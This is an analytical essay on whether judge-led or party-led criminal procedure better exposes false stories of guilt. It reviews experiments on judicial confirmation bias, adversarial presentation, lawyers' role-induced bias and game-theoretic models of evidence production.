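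In the first, Schünemann divided 45 participants into two groups. One read an investigation file that pointed to guilt, and the other read a file that pointed both ways. Participants in both groups stated in writing whether they would send the case to trial. They then all read the same trial record, which Schünemann had put together to point both ways too. Those who had first read the incriminating file convicted more often and felt surer of their verdict.

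The other two come from a doctoral thesis by Bandilla, who worked with Schünemann. Bandilla gave 34 trainee lawyers the file and the trial record of a contested case. For some of them, the record ended with a defence witness unexpectedly accusing the prosecution's witnesses of lying and of plotting against the defendant. Of the trainees who read this accusation, 80 per cent convicted the defendant, against 68 per cent of the others, which is the opposite of what one would expect. Barton probably makes too much of this result, since the percentages fit 12 trainees out of 15 and 13 out of 19, and two votes the other way would have wiped out the gap. The trainees' ratings of the witnesses are more telling. Those who had read the accusation found the prosecution's witnesses significantly *more* credible, as if they had defended their view of the case by building up the testimony under attack.

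In Bandilla's second experiment, 35 judges and prosecutors worked through a long trial record on a computer. Some had received the whole investigation file a few days earlier. All the participants with the file convicted, a significantly higher rate than among those without it. They also remembered the testimony of a defence witness, who appeared near the end of the record, less accurately and attributed to him things he had never said. Pennington and Hastie had found much the same in jurors, who remembered their own additions to a story as testimony.

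These samples are small, and the effect depends on the case. An earlier experiment by Schünemann failed, which he attributed to not having made the evidence ambiguous enough. Barton concluded that the file biases judges when the question is whether the defendant did it, the evidence points both ways and the witnesses are unreliable (Bandilla's were prison inmates). He expected little or no effect where there is solid forensic evidence. This limits what the experiments show about criminal trials in general, but it is less reassuring about narrative error, because a false story can fit all the evidence only in a case that lacks decisive proof.

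In *Perseverance in Courtroom Decisions*, Schünemann and Bandilla (1989) reviewed their own work and American experiments. They found that the most neutral results came from a judge who actively conducts the trial but knows nothing about the case beforehand. If they are right, the harm comes from reading the file, and a judge can question witnesses without having read it. Damaška would reply that the judge's questions will then be worse.

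### What judges choose to look for

The German participants could only read what the experimenters gave them. Rassin also asked judges what they would investigate next, which makes his study the most direct test of the second premise.

In 2018, 105 Dutch criminal judges at a compulsory training event each read a ten-page file about a young man who had been beaten up in the street. Shortly before the attack, the victim had got the better of a stranger in an exchange of remarks, and the police believed the stranger had followed him to take revenge. The suspect had confessed. The victim and his girlfriend had both picked out his photograph, but another eyewitness had recognised nobody in the photographs.

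Rassin wrote two versions of the file and randomly gave each judge one. In the first, the victim's memory loss was mild and temporary, and the suspect was mentally healthy, had damaged some property at the age of eleven, and had a trustworthy-looking face. In the second, the victim had permanently lost his memory and command of language, the suspect was a psychopath with three previous assaults and an untrustworthy-looking face, and the evidence in his favour came later in the file. None of these differences is legally relevant to whether he did it. Yet 62 per cent of the judges who read the second version convicted him, compared with 32 per cent of those who read the first.

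The judges then chose from 18 further lines of investigation. Earlier research had classed half of these as likely to incriminate the suspect and half as likely to clear him. The average number that each judge chose depended on the verdict he or she had just given:

| Lines of investigation chosen | Judges who acquitted (55) | Judges who convicted (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to incriminate | 2.35 | 2.34 |
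| Likely to exonerate | 1.75 | 0.76 |

Judges who had convicted wanted as much further evidence of guilt as those who had acquitted, but less than half as much evidence of innocence. If the second premise were right, each group would have wanted about as much evidence of innocence as of guilt. The convicting judges wanted three times as much evidence of guilt as of innocence, and even the acquitting judges wanted somewhat more evidence of guilt.

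What counts as incriminating is debatable. Testing the victim's clothes for the suspect's DNA is on the incriminating list, but finding none would help the suspect. Of the judges with the unfriendly file, 95 per cent asked for the test, as did 66 per cent of those with the friendly file, and some of them may have been looking for a fact that could settle the matter either way. The confession gives a cleaner comparison. Both groups had the same confession, but 56 per cent of the judges with the friendly file wanted someone to check whether the police had questioned the suspect properly, compared with 33 per cent of the others.

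Rassin acknowledges other limits. He had no neutral version of the file, so the experiment can't show which group was further from the right answer. He also changed several details at once. The judges never learned what their investigations would have found, so the experiment shows that their search was lopsided but not that this leads to a wrong verdict.

One of the details he changed, the criminal record, may not have mattered much. In online experiments with 1,432 participants in the United States, Engel, Golder and Rahal found that a defendant's criminal history never made a guilty verdict significantly more likely. Evidence from an unauthorised wiretap, which the participants should also have ignored, had a strong effect. The participants were not Dutch judges, but the result suggests that not every irrelevant detail in a file biases the verdict.

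### Judges who have already decided something

An investigating judge also acts on the case file, by charging people or seeking their detention. Experiments in Sweden suggest that people become more committed to a suspicion when they act on it than when they only learn about it.

In one of them, 64 Swedish judges read eight scenarios. In some they decided whether to detain the suspect before trial, and in others they learned what a colleague had decided. Then they assessed the evidence and gave a verdict. The judges found detained defendants less trustworthy in general. When they had ordered the detention themselves, they also rated the incriminating evidence and the evidence as a whole as stronger, and convicted more often, than when a colleague had ordered it. Some of this difference may be due to selection, since a judge who chooses to detain someone probably already found the evidence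 strong, while a judge who hears of a colleague's decision may disagree with it. The earlier detention decision made no difference to how the judges rated a new, ambiguous piece of evidence.

Prosecutors seem to have a similar turning point. Lidén, Gräns and Juslin (2019), in *From devil's advocate to crime fighter*, found that Swedish prosecutors could argue against their own suspicions before charging anyone and remained reasonably balanced while deciding whether to charge, but began to favour guilt once they had pressed charges. A comparison group of 60 law and psychology students favoured guilt throughout when the suspect was under arrest. This is the best support for the second premise. Trained officials can weigh both sides until they press charges, and apparently do it better than beginners.

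The same researchers looked at questioning, which worried Damaška. In Lidén, Gräns and Juslin's *The Presumption of Guilt in Suspect Interrogations*, 60 Swedish police officers went through twelve scenarios. They either decided whether to apprehend the suspect or learned that another officer or a prosecutor had decided, and then prepared interrogation questions. According to Engel's survey, police officers tend to be biased against suspects they have arrested themselves.

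### Small effects and missing ones

Later and larger studies have not always found much bias. The most careful German test since Mannheim, published in 2022, used 143 legal professionals, 102 of them judges and most of the rest prosecutors. They read about a badly injured victim whose father was the suspect, and then a witness statement that supported the suspicion. A second witness had heard a voice. Half of the participants read that she recognised it as the father's, and the other half that she thought it sounded much too young to be his. Both versions described her and the circumstances in the same way, so an unbiased reader should have rated her the same in each.

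The participants rated her trustworthiness and the reliability of her statement about the same whether or not the statement contradicted the suspicion. On the third measure, how good the conditions for hearing the voice had been, they gave lower ratings when it did. The effect was small, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation, and a test of all three measures together found no significant difference. A follow-up with 519 students found a small bias on two of the measures. Law students did no better than students of other subjects, and a stronger initial suspicion did not make the bias worse.

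Even the one positive finding among the professionals could reflect sound reasoning. Someone with good grounds for suspecting the father might reasonably infer that a witness who reported a young voice had misheard. But if the suspicion is wrong, they will have discounted the witness who could have corrected it.

Kuhn, Enescu, Capus and colleagues (2008), in *Wird das Gerichtsurteil von der Reihenfolge der angehörten Zeugenaussagen beeinflusst?*, tested whether the order of witnesses affects the verdict. They sent a twenty-minute film of an invented hit-and-run trial to all 1,831 Swiss criminal judges, and 208 replied. The film showed an expert witness for the prosecution and two defence witnesses, in one of six orders. If judges kept their first impressions, the early witnesses should have influenced them most. The expert's place in the order made no difference. The defence's alibi witness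 seemed to help the driver more when heard early, but that result was not statistically significant. The other defence witness, an eyewitness, helped him more when heard late, a result that was only just significant.

The Swiss researchers concluded that the last evidence weighs most. The three tests pointed in three different directions, so they do not support such a firm conclusion, but they do count against the idea that judges make up their minds after the first witness. The Swiss judges had no case file and had made no earlier decision in the case. The study is therefore compatible with the Mannheim and Swedish results, in which the problem began with a case file or an earlier decision.

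Herke (2026), in *The Role of Confirmation Bias in Criminal Proceedings*, examines the investigation of a bank robbery at Mór in Hungary. A single case study can show how a suspicion grew stronger, but not how often this happens to officials who mean to be fair.

Together, the experiments show bias in some conditions, but much less than the Mannheim results alone would suggest. They do not show that professional training prevents it. Zenker (2018) observes that many judges expect laypeople to misjudge which evidence is relevant but expect to mostly avoid this mistake themselves, and that some fifty years of research do not support this confidence.

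### Three replies

Defenders of judge-led procedure can say, first, that a judge who has read the file convicts more often because the file contains information. This is a good objection. Suppose that a file justifies odds of 4 to 1 on guilt, and that the trial evidence is perfectly balanced, with a likelihood ratio of 1. Someone who has seen only the trial might start at even odds and stay there. The rule for updating is

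odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

so the two judges end up at

with the file: 4 × 1 = 4, or 80 per cent

without it: 1 × 1 = 1, or 50 per cent

and the first will convict more often without being biased at all. The conviction rates in Schünemann's and Bandilla's experiments therefore prove little by themselves.

In a real trial, though, the file and the hearing overlap, because the witness who testifies is often the one whose statement is in the file. If a judge counts the statement once when reading it and again when hearing it, the odds rise to 16 to 1 (4 × 4), or 94 per cent, when the evidence supports only 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. The objection also doesn't explain why participants who knew the file attributed statements to the defence witness that the witness hadn't made, or why trainees trusted witnesses more after someone had accused them of lying. And even a judge who reasons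 perfectly from a file depends on whoever compiled it, as at Outreau.

The second reply is that written vignettes are not trials. A real judge sees the witnesses, has much longer to think, and knows that a real person may go to prison. Engel accepts that experiments are artificial by design and that researchers can hardly test the combined effect of all the rules that surround a judge. But the problem has persisted with more realistic materials. In Spamann and Klöhn's *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (2016), 32 American federal judges spent 55 minutes on a slightly altered version of a real appeal from an international tribunal. Law professors had predicted that a precedent would affect the decision more than irrelevant facts about the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the irrelevant facts, according to Engel, had a strong one. The judges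 were deciding a question of law, so the experiment did not directly test how they handle false stories, but it suggests that working on a case longer and more seriously does not by itself stop irrelevant facts from influencing a judge.

Investigators could also be less neutral in real proceedings than in experiments. An investigating judge may have spent a year on the theory that the suspect is guilty, with each stage of the inquiry building on the last, while a participant in an experiment has spent half an hour on it and has nobody to answer to.

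The third reply is that the system corrects errors through panels, written reasons and appeals. Barton uses the point about panels against the Mannheim experiments, noting that the members of a German panel who have read the file are usually in a minority. Engel reports experimental evidence that panels make fewer errors than judges sitting alone, even if their votes are simply added up. But he also cites a study in which lay members who had not seen the pre-trial information were at a disadvantage in deliberation against professional judges who had. The minority who have read the file may therefore have disproportionate influence.

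The evidence on written reasons in Engel's survey is mixed. Judges who had to set out their reasons before deciding showed less bias, but in another experiment judges used their reasons to justify a biased decision afterwards. A duty to write reasons therefore helps most when the judge writes before making up his or her mind. The prospect of an appeal also made people more accurate in the one experiment Engel cites, apparently because people dislike being overturned. All these corrections affect how a judge weighs the evidence, but they don't produce evidence that nobody looked for, and Rassin's judges went wrong while searching for evidence.

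The replies lower the estimate of the amount of bias, but the second premise is still too strong as stated. A weaker version still holds: a trained official with no stake can investigate both sides until he or she has settled on a theory and acted on it.

### What a balanced search could still miss

Even if an investigator did keep searching evenly, it would depend on the target of the search whether a false story was exposed, as the third premise claims. To find one of Mackor and van Koppen's discriminating facts, an investigator needs a particular rival story, and a general duty to look for evidence of innocence does not supply one.

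Rassin has proposed that fact-finders write down two competing scenarios and note how well each piece of evidence fits both. He admits that just asking people to think about alternatives has had limited effect so far. The Swedish researchers who tested the 64 judges tried a related method on 80 law students, asking half of them to rate each piece of evidence separately before judging the whole. That half thought the total evidence was weaker than the other half did, but reached the same verdicts.

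Even when a fact turns up that could show a story is false, someone has to be willing to give up the story. In 2005 a German court convicted the wife of Rudolf Rupp, a farmer, and a daughter's former boyfriend of killing him. The judges found that the killers had cut up the body and fed it to the farm animals, although investigators had found no trace of blood at the supposed scene. In March 2009 Rupp's car and body were recovered from the Danube. The courts at first still refused a retrial. They reasoned that Rupp might have died in some other way, but that this did not affect the finding that the two had planned to kill him, waited for him to come home, and killed him.

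## Whether two opposing parties correct the judge's first impression

The German judges held on to most of their story about Rudolf Rupp even after his body was recovered from the Danube. A common-law lawyer might reply that nobody should rely on a court to attack its own story, and that this should be done by an opponent who stands to lose if the court believes it. The American legal scholar Lon Fuller made the best-known version of this argument. He warned that people judge "too swiftly in terms of the familiar", and thought that a contest between two sides keeps them from judging until they have heard both.

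A contest between two parties can catch a false story only if someone wants to discredit the story and has the means to do it. Hearing from both sides must also keep the judge or jury undecided for longer, and the contest must correct the evidence more than it distorts it.

### Who wants to break the story

The claim about motive seems to be the part of the argument least open to doubt. Markus argues in *A Theory of Trial Advocacy* that, in conflicts between people, neutral investigators are less motivated to succeed than partisans. An innocent defendant facing ten years in prison cares more about finding the flaw in the prosecution's story than any official does.

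But a guilty defendant is just as keen to discredit a true story, so the contest helps a court tell true stories from false ones only if false stories are easier to discredit. Suppose that prosecutors bring 1,000 cases, 800 with a true story and 200 with a false one, and that defence lawyers discredit half of the false stories and a tenth of the true ones. Of the 820 stories that remain, 720 are true, which raises the share of true stories from 80 to 88 per cent. If the lawyers instead discredit half of each kind, 500 stories remain and the share that are true is still 80 per cent. Either way, the court convicts 100 innocent people instead of 200, but in the second example it has become no better at recognising a false story, and 400 guilty people go free.

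A defendant may also attack the wrong part of the story. The defendants at Outreau each wanted to show that they had not taken part in the abuse ring. Because each believed the ring was real, they had little reason to argue that it had never existed.

Sometimes neither side wants a fact to come out. Damaška points out that under adversarial procedure the parties may even agree to keep certain facts from the court, which continental procedure forbids. Suppose a witness to a fight knows that the victim and the defendant were selling drugs together. Her evidence might explain the fight, but both sides may prefer not to ask her about the drugs.

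### Who searches harder

In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began laboratory tests of the claims made for adversarial procedure. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) asked whether partisan lawyers look harder for evidence than neutral ones.

In one experiment, 104 first-year law students acted as lawyers in a case about two friends, Adams and Zemp, who had been gambling heavily together. In a tavern, Zemp knocked Adams to the floor and threw something in his direction. Adams then stabbed Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass. The students collected facts about whether this was lawful self-defence. Half worked for a client and would earn more if the client won. The other half had to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and their pay was the same whatever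 the verdict. Each student also learned which job the lawyer on the other side had.

The students bought facts from the experimenters with points that they believed counted towards their pay. Each further fact cost more than the last, much as a real inquiry gets harder once the easy leads run out. The experimenters controlled what the students found, so that 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the facts favoured their side. These are the average numbers of facts that each lawyer bought:

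| Share of facts favouring the lawyer's side | Both lawyers serve the court | Both lawyers serve clients |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19.0 | 27.5 |
| 50% | 21.6 | 19.6 |
| 75% | 23.5 | 17.0 |

Lawyers with a client searched significantly harder than lawyers serving the court, but only when most of the facts were against their client. The other differences could be due to chance, since each average comes from just eight or ten students. When both lawyers served the court, the averages ranged from 19.0 to 23.5, even though the experimenters had to choose arbitrarily which facts to call favourable.

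American theorists had claimed that partisan lawyers bring out more of the relevant facts in general. The experiment did not support this. Pairs of lawyers presented an average of 18 to 20 different facts to the judge, whether or not they were partisan.

The mix of facts the judge heard did depend on whom the lawyers served. Lawyers who served the court passed on good and bad facts in roughly the proportions they had found, while lawyers with a client held back almost everything that hurt the client. When the evidence ran 25 to 75 against one side, the judge heard it as 25 to 75 from two neutral lawyers, but as about 36 to 64 from two partisans.

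The averages in the table explain most of this shift. If each partisan presents only the facts that help, the judge hears

weaker side: 0.25 × 27.5 ≈ 6.9 facts

stronger side: 0.75 × 17.0 ≈ 12.8 facts

or about 35 per cent to 65. If both had bought the same number of facts, the judge would have heard 25 to 75, even though each side was hiding whatever hurt it. The weaker side gained because its lawyer worked harder than the opponent.

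Lind and colleagues see this as a correction for sampling error. The first evidence found may not be typical of the whole, and neutral lawyers pass that error on to the judge. This is the most encouraging result in the series for an innocent defendant, because an untypical first sample can easily produce a false story. But a guilty defendant with a weak case gets the same help. The researchers concede that if the first evidence was typical, the contest makes the better case look weaker than it is. The experiment also guaranteed that a lawyer who kept paying would keep finding helpful facts at the same rate, whereas a real lawyer may pay an investigator for a month and find nothing.

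The researchers also paired one partisan lawyer with one neutral lawyer, which they compared to German criminal courts, where the defence lawyer serves the client and the prosecutor is less of an advocate than in America. This always favoured the partisan's client. Balanced evidence reached the judge as 60 to 40 in the client's favour, and evidence that favoured the client by 75 to 25 became 88 to 12. If the client is the defendant, this should produce fewer false convictions, but simply because it tilts every case towards acquittal.

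### The means to do it

The defence at Outreau had reason to look for evidence but could not investigate on its own. Alain Marécaux's lawyer had to ask the investigating judge for each inquiry, and the judge refused. Under adversarial procedure, a defence lawyer can gather evidence independently, but this takes time and money.

The laboratory result is less reassuring for lawyers with many cases. In a *Book Review* of Thibaut and Walker's collected experiments, Diamond and Zeisel (1977) point out that each student had a single case to win or lose, while an overburdened public defender has many. When the evidence looks bad, such a lawyer may look for a good plea bargain and spend the time on cases with a better chance. An innocent client whose case looks hopeless would then get less of the lawyer's effort than other clients, whereas the experiment suggests that this client would get more.

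Cross-examination is the other way to expose a false story. The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called it the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Damaška complained that lawyers tended to accept this claim on faith. He agreed that a hostile questioner may be better at exposing a faulty memory or a deception, but he was much less sure of this than of the advantage of letting the judge suspend judgement. The Saint-Omer trial gives some support to both men. The defence lawyers' questions led Thierry Delay to say that only four people had taken part in the abuse, but the court still convicted six others.

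### The tavern-brawl experiment

Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested Fuller's claim directly in 1972, in the best-known experiment of the series. The case was a very similar tavern brawl, in which a man had responded to an assault with force, and the question was whether he had gone beyond lawful self-defence. The researchers wrote fifty short statements of fact, half suggesting that his force was justified and half that it was not.

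College students sat as judges in panels. Before the trial, the researchers led half of them to expect guilt by reading them a series of cases in which the same kind of act had usually been unlawful. All the judges learned two alternative tests for self-defence: a person may use no more force than he himself thinks necessary, or no more than a reasonable person would think necessary.

In the "adversary" version, two students sat at separate tables labelled "prosecution" and "defense". One announced the twenty-five damaging facts and the other the twenty-five favourable ones. In the "nonadversary" version, one person announced all fifty, in the same two groups. Some judges heard the damaging facts first and others heard them last.

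Judges who had been led to expect guilt were significantly more likely to find the defendant guilty when one person presented all the facts than when two people presented them. The difference was greatest partway through, when these judges had heard only the damaging facts. The number of presenters made no significant difference among judges who had not been led to expect guilt. The side presented last had more influence, as in the Swiss study of judges.

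The result partway through came before the defence had spoken, so hearing a second story cannot explain what protected the judges at that point. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people expect a partisan to be one-sided and discount what he or she tells them, but assume that a single presenter is balanced and listen less critically. Thierry Marembert similarly said that the Outreau appeal judges assumed the investigating judge's work was already balanced. If this explanation is right, some of the benefit comes from knowing that a speaker is partisan, and a court could get that benefit without a full contest.

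### What Damaška thought the experiment had tested

Damaška accepted the results, but he denied that they showed which procedure is better at finding the truth.

In a real trial, witnesses lie or misremember, and the court has to decide whom to believe. The student judges instead heard facts that they were apparently meant to take as true, and decided only whether the law excused the defendant. Damaška thought this was closer to hearing closing speeches than to hearing evidence, and continental courts also hear closing speeches from both sides. The objection is especially serious for narrative error, because nobody in the experiment could discover that a story was false.

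The researchers also had no independent way to establish whether the defendant had acted lawfully, so the judges who followed their expectation may have been right. Damaška's criticism goes a little too far here. If the evidence really was balanced, a criminal court that requires proof beyond reasonable doubt should acquit, so the additional guilty verdicts were mistakes by that standard. But the judges had not been told to apply it, and Damaška suspected that the difference might have disappeared if they had. The implanted expectation may also not have been a bias, since someone who hears that most acts of a certain kind were unlawful has learned something about how the law treats them.

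Damaška's most damaging objection is that the judge in the "nonadversary" version sat and listened instead of asking questions. Damaška regarded the judge's own questioning as the essence of the continental method, and an experiment without it leaves out every advantage the method might have. The researchers knew their version was not the pure form of that method, but they believed they had moved considerably towards it.

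These objections mean the 1972 experiment can't serve as a comparison of two legal systems. It still supports the narrower claim that, in a close case, listeners who already expect guilt are less likely to follow that expectation if two people present the two sides. Damaška conceded something close to this. Student jurors in Pennington and Hastie's study convicted less often when the defence's evidence was also presented as a story, which gives the claim some support, although a weak defence story seems not to help.

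### What lawyers do to witnesses

The contest begins before the trial, when each side interviews its witnesses. Damaška thought that this one-sided interviewing seriously damaged testimony. He argued that all questioning distorts memory to some extent, but less so when the questioner is less partisan.

Sheppard and Vidmar (1980), in *Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence*, tested this with a film, much as Damaška had proposed for comparing the two kinds of trial. Across two experiments, 103 students watched a filmed fight. Other students then interviewed them, acting either as a lawyer for one side or as a neutral lawyer. A week after seeing the fight, these witnesses testified about it.

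Witnesses interviewed by a partisan lawyer tended to favour that lawyer's client, though they had no stake in the case themselves. The size of the effect depended on the lawyer's "Machiavellianism", a measure of how ready a person is to manipulate others. Partisan lawyers who scored low on it often ended up with testimony that hurt their own clients. People who had not seen the film then judged the case from the witnesses' testimony, and the bias it carried from the lawyers affected both their impression of the facts and their view of who was responsible.

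Sheppard and Vidmar thought trained lawyers would probably have a stronger effect than students, though they accepted that real trials may have safeguards their simulation lacked. The most obvious one, cross-examination, works badly here because a witness whose memory has shifted in this way is not lying and will sound sincere.

If both sides have witnesses, the two distortions may partly cancel out. But an innocent defendant who was at home alone has no witness to call, so nothing offsets the distortion in the prosecution witnesses' memories. Inquisitorial procedure reduces this danger by keeping lawyers away from witnesses before trial, but official investigators can still suggest answers to them. According to the Belgian police, Myriam Badaoui agreed with whatever investigators put to her.

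### What the contest does to the lawyers

Advocates' own beliefs also drift towards the side they are assigned to argue. This is called role-induced bias, and Engel and Glöckner tested whether money could reverse it.

The researchers gave 149 students in Bonn a case about money stolen from a company safe. A technician was at least 95 per cent sure that he had seen Hans, an employee, hurrying out of the accountant's office, and few people knew the code to the safe. But somebody had seen Hans soon afterwards in a place that would have been hard to reach in that time. The researchers randomly made each student an intern for the prosecution or the defence, and the students spent twenty minutes outlining their side's argument. Their job was then over, and they could earn €5 by correctly predicting how a real court had decided the case. Four judges in Oldenburg had considered the same evidence,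 and three would have convicted.

Among the prosecution's interns, 64 per cent predicted a conviction, compared with 50 per cent of the defence's. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 92 people and a €100 prize, paid out in one case in ten, the figures were 56 and 40 per cent. The statistical support for each difference is modest, but the gap did not shrink when the prize was much larger.

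The students had looked up the evidence for and against Hans about equally often, but each side marked down the evidence that hurt its case and changed its view of the helpful evidence much less. Rassin's Dutch judges failed differently, by neglecting to look for evidence of innocence. The half of the students who took longer over their prediction showed no clear bias, although the experiment cannot show whether thinking longer removed the bias or less biased people took more time.

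Being assigned a side can quickly bias how people judge a case. In Spamann's *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (2020), 391 American law students argued or judged a mock Supreme Court case on insider trading in class. Over half of the students assigned to the government predicted that the government would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those assigned to the defendant. The students who played judges came in between. Most of the classes had received their roles no more than about 40 minutes earlier. Reminding some students to answer as neutral observers before they made their predictions had no detectable effect, but in an earlier bargaining experiment that Spamann describes, the bias disappeared when people had to write down the weaknesses of their own case. Spamann's students were predicting the answer to a legal question, so the experiment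 does not show that they would have misread a witness.

A review, *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), argues that playing an adversarial role shifts a person's beliefs, judgements and interpretation of the evidence towards that role.

Defenders of party-led trials can accept all of this. The system expects lawyers to be partisan and leaves the decision to someone else, and a lawyer who believes in a client may well work harder. But this reply only addresses what happens in front of the judge. Lawyers also make decisions that no judge sees. For example, a prosecutor who has come to believe a false story will tend to think that an unresolved detail isn't worth another week of investigation.

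Plea bargaining is another such decision. Engel and Glöckner ran a third, small experiment in which 29 students negotiated a penalty after preparing their side's argument. The instructions made clear that predicting the verdict accurately was in their own side's interest. Students on the prosecution side still demanded significantly higher penalties than those on the defence side would accept, and half of the defence students refused to offer any penalty. Cases that do end in a bargain never go to trial, where the contest between the parties is supposed to expose a false story.

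### Accuracy and the feeling of fairness

*Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (Crombag, 2003) summarises Thibaut and Walker's conclusions: adversarial procedure is better at establishing the facts and combating bias, and people prefer it whatever they are used to at home. The claim about facts went well beyond the evidence. Diamond and Zeisel also objected that the experiments exaggerated the contrast between the two systems. Continental criminal trials have opposing lawyers who propose evidence and ask questions, and some of the "inquisitorial" procedures in the experiments were, in their view, parodies of actual inquisitorial trials.

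In 1978 the two researchers themselves took a different view of truth. Their article *A Theory of Procedure* grew out of a debate about whether to create a "science court" for disputed scientific questions. According to Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, they divided disputes into two main kinds. In a cognitive conflict, such as a scientific disagreement, everybody gains from the correct answer. In a conflict of interest, one side's gain is the other's loss, and the aim is to divide what is at stake justly between them.

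They recommended inquisitorial procedure for cognitive conflicts because one disinterested person who controls the inquiry can follow a single strategy for selecting information, which makes that person more likely to find what matters and less likely to lose track of it. They recommended adversarial procedure for conflicts of interest because the parties know their own circumstances best and will feel that they had a fair chance to influence the result. They accepted that evidence from interested parties may be biased.

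The researchers who ran the best-known experiments supporting party-led trials ended up preferring an inquiry controlled by one person when the goal is to find the truth. They avoided applying this conclusion to the courts by classing all litigation as conflict of interest, including disputes over who committed a crime. They argued that a court's findings of fact matter mainly for dividing the outcome between the parties, whereas scientists continue to rely on their findings.

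That is hard to accept in a criminal case. The state and the defendant want incompatible results, but whether the defendant killed the victim is a question of fact, and no outcome is just if the court gets it wrong. The state has no legitimate interest in convicting the wrong person. In Sevier's own experiments, members of the public thought a "whodunit" murder case was much more about truth than about justice. They thought the same of the guilt phase of a trial, but thought sentencing was mainly about justice. By Thibaut and Walker's reasoning, a judge-led procedure should therefore decide who did it.

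The remaining claim, that people everywhere prefer adversarial procedure, is about how fair a procedure feels. In *Procedure*, LaTour, Houlden and colleagues (1976) had 128 students in North Carolina and 128 in Hamburg compare twelve ways of settling a dispute, from one in which the decision-maker controlled everything to one in which the parties bargained alone. The researchers expected people to favour procedures that let the parties control the evidence and a third person control the decision. In *Reactions to Procedural Models for Adjudicative Conflict Resolution*, Lind, Erickson and colleagues (1978) found that students in the United States, England, France and Germany all preferred the adversarial procedure to three others. Reviewing this research, Lind, Huo and Tyler (1994) report only minor differences between Americans and Western Europeans.

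The agreement is not universal. *Procedural Justice and Culture*, which compared students in the United States and Hong Kong, notes that all the earlier evidence had come from Western countries. Sevier cites a later study in which Dutch participants preferred inquisitorial procedure and thought it fairer, while Americans preferred adversarial procedure.

A preference for adversarial procedure is poor evidence that it is accurate. LaTour and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which everyone liked adversarial procedure best, but people with the evidence against them liked it more than their opponents did, and liked inquisitorial procedure less. This makes sense if a party's control over the evidence helps the weaker side, as the fact-buying experiment suggests. Both innocent people facing a false story and guilty people facing a true one have good reason to want that control.

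People distinguish between truth and justice when they judge a trial procedure. *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff* (Sevier, 2014) reports two studies in which people expected adversarial procedure to produce more justice than truth, and inquisitorial procedure to do the reverse. The outcome of a dispute strongly affected how much truth and justice people thought the adversarial procedure had produced, but did not affect their view of the inquisitorial one. So an innocent person who loses a party-led trial may well stop believing in the procedure, while one wronged by an investigating judge may still believe that the procedure finds the truth.

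## When each procedure brings out hidden facts

People's expectations of a procedure are a poor guide to whether it finds the truth. Economists have tried to work out which procedure will bring a decisive fact before the court, depending on who knows it at the start. They assume that each party wants to win and will hide whatever hurts its case. Most of their models concern civil disputes over money and assume that judges reason almost perfectly. Real criminal trials are messier, but the models help to distinguish the reasons a fact stays hidden.

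### Two extremes or an average

Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weigh the parties' better information against the neutrality of an ideal investigator. In their model of adversarial procedure, each party produces the piece of evidence that helps it most, and the court bases its decision on those two extremes. Under inquisitorial procedure, the investigator reports the average of a sample. Gathering evidence is costly under both procedures. They find that neither always does better.

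Suppose a court needs to know how long a suspect was out of sight on the night of a killing. Ten witnesses could each give an independent estimate, and these estimates are right on average. In a party-led trial, the prosecution calls the witness with the longest estimate, the defence calls the one with the shortest, and the court takes the midpoint. In a judge-led trial, the investigating judge hears all ten witnesses and takes the mean of their estimates.

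Suppose first that the estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 hour (a uniform distribution), so that the true answer is half an hour. Both methods are right on average, but single results stray from the truth by different amounts. With n witnesses, the variances are

midpoint: 1 / (2(n + 1)(n + 2)) = 1/264 when n = 10

mean: 1 / (12n) = 1/120 when n = 10

so the contest is more than twice as precise. The judge would need 22 witnesses to match it, although the parties must know what all ten would say in order to pick the right two.

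Now suppose that most estimates are short but a few are very long, following an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 hour. The shortest of ten estimates averages 0.1 hours and the longest about 2.93, so their midpoint averages about 1.51 hours, while the true value is 1 hour.

| Spread of the estimates | True answer | Midpoint, on average | Typical error of the midpoint | Mean, on average | Typical error of the mean |
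|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 30 min | 30 min | 4 min | 30 min | 5 min |
| Exponential | 60 min | 91 min | 49 min | 60 min | 19 min |

Extra witnesses make the bias worse. With a hundred, the midpoint averages about 2.6 hours, because the prosecution has more chances to find somebody with a wild estimate. A court that knew the pattern could scale the midpoint down, but its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) would still be about 25 minutes.

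The contest between the parties therefore works well when there is a limit to how misleading the most one-sided evidence can be. Criminal cases often have no such limit. In the Outreau case, for example, Myriam Badaoui was willing to accuse almost anyone, and a prosecutor looking for the most damaging witness would have called her.

### What a court can learn from silence

Hyun Song Shin made the strongest theoretical case for party-led procedure in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1996). He compared an arbitrator who investigates a dispute with one who listens to two self-interested parties. He assumed that the investigator is, on average, as well informed as the parties, and still found the party-led procedure strictly better.

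A court can place the burden of proof on the party more likely to have evidence. If that party produces nothing, it probably has nothing to produce. An investigator who finds nothing learns much less, because the search could have failed whichever party was right.

In a simplified example, an accuser and a defendant are equally likely to be in the right, and either can hide proof but not forge it. A defendant who is in the right can prove it 90 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for an accuser who is in the right. An investigator finds the truth 60 per cent of the time, the average of the two, and otherwise decides for the defendant.

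| Procedure | Defendant wrongly loses | Defendant wrongly wins | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest, burden on the defendant | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Contest, burden on the accuser | 0% | 35% | 35% |
| Investigator | 0% | 20% | 20% |

With the burden of proof on the defendant, the contest makes a quarter as many errors as the investigator. The gain comes from the difference in how often each party can prove a good case. If both could do so 60 per cent of the time, this simple contest would err in 20 per cent of cases, just as the investigator does, though in Shin's fuller model the contest is still strictly better. Shin attributes the advantage to increasing returns: the better informed a party already is, the more a further improvement in its information is worth. In the table's first row, raising the accuser's chance of having proof from 30 to 40 per cent would change nothing, while raising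 the defendant's from 90 to 100 per cent would remove the remaining errors.

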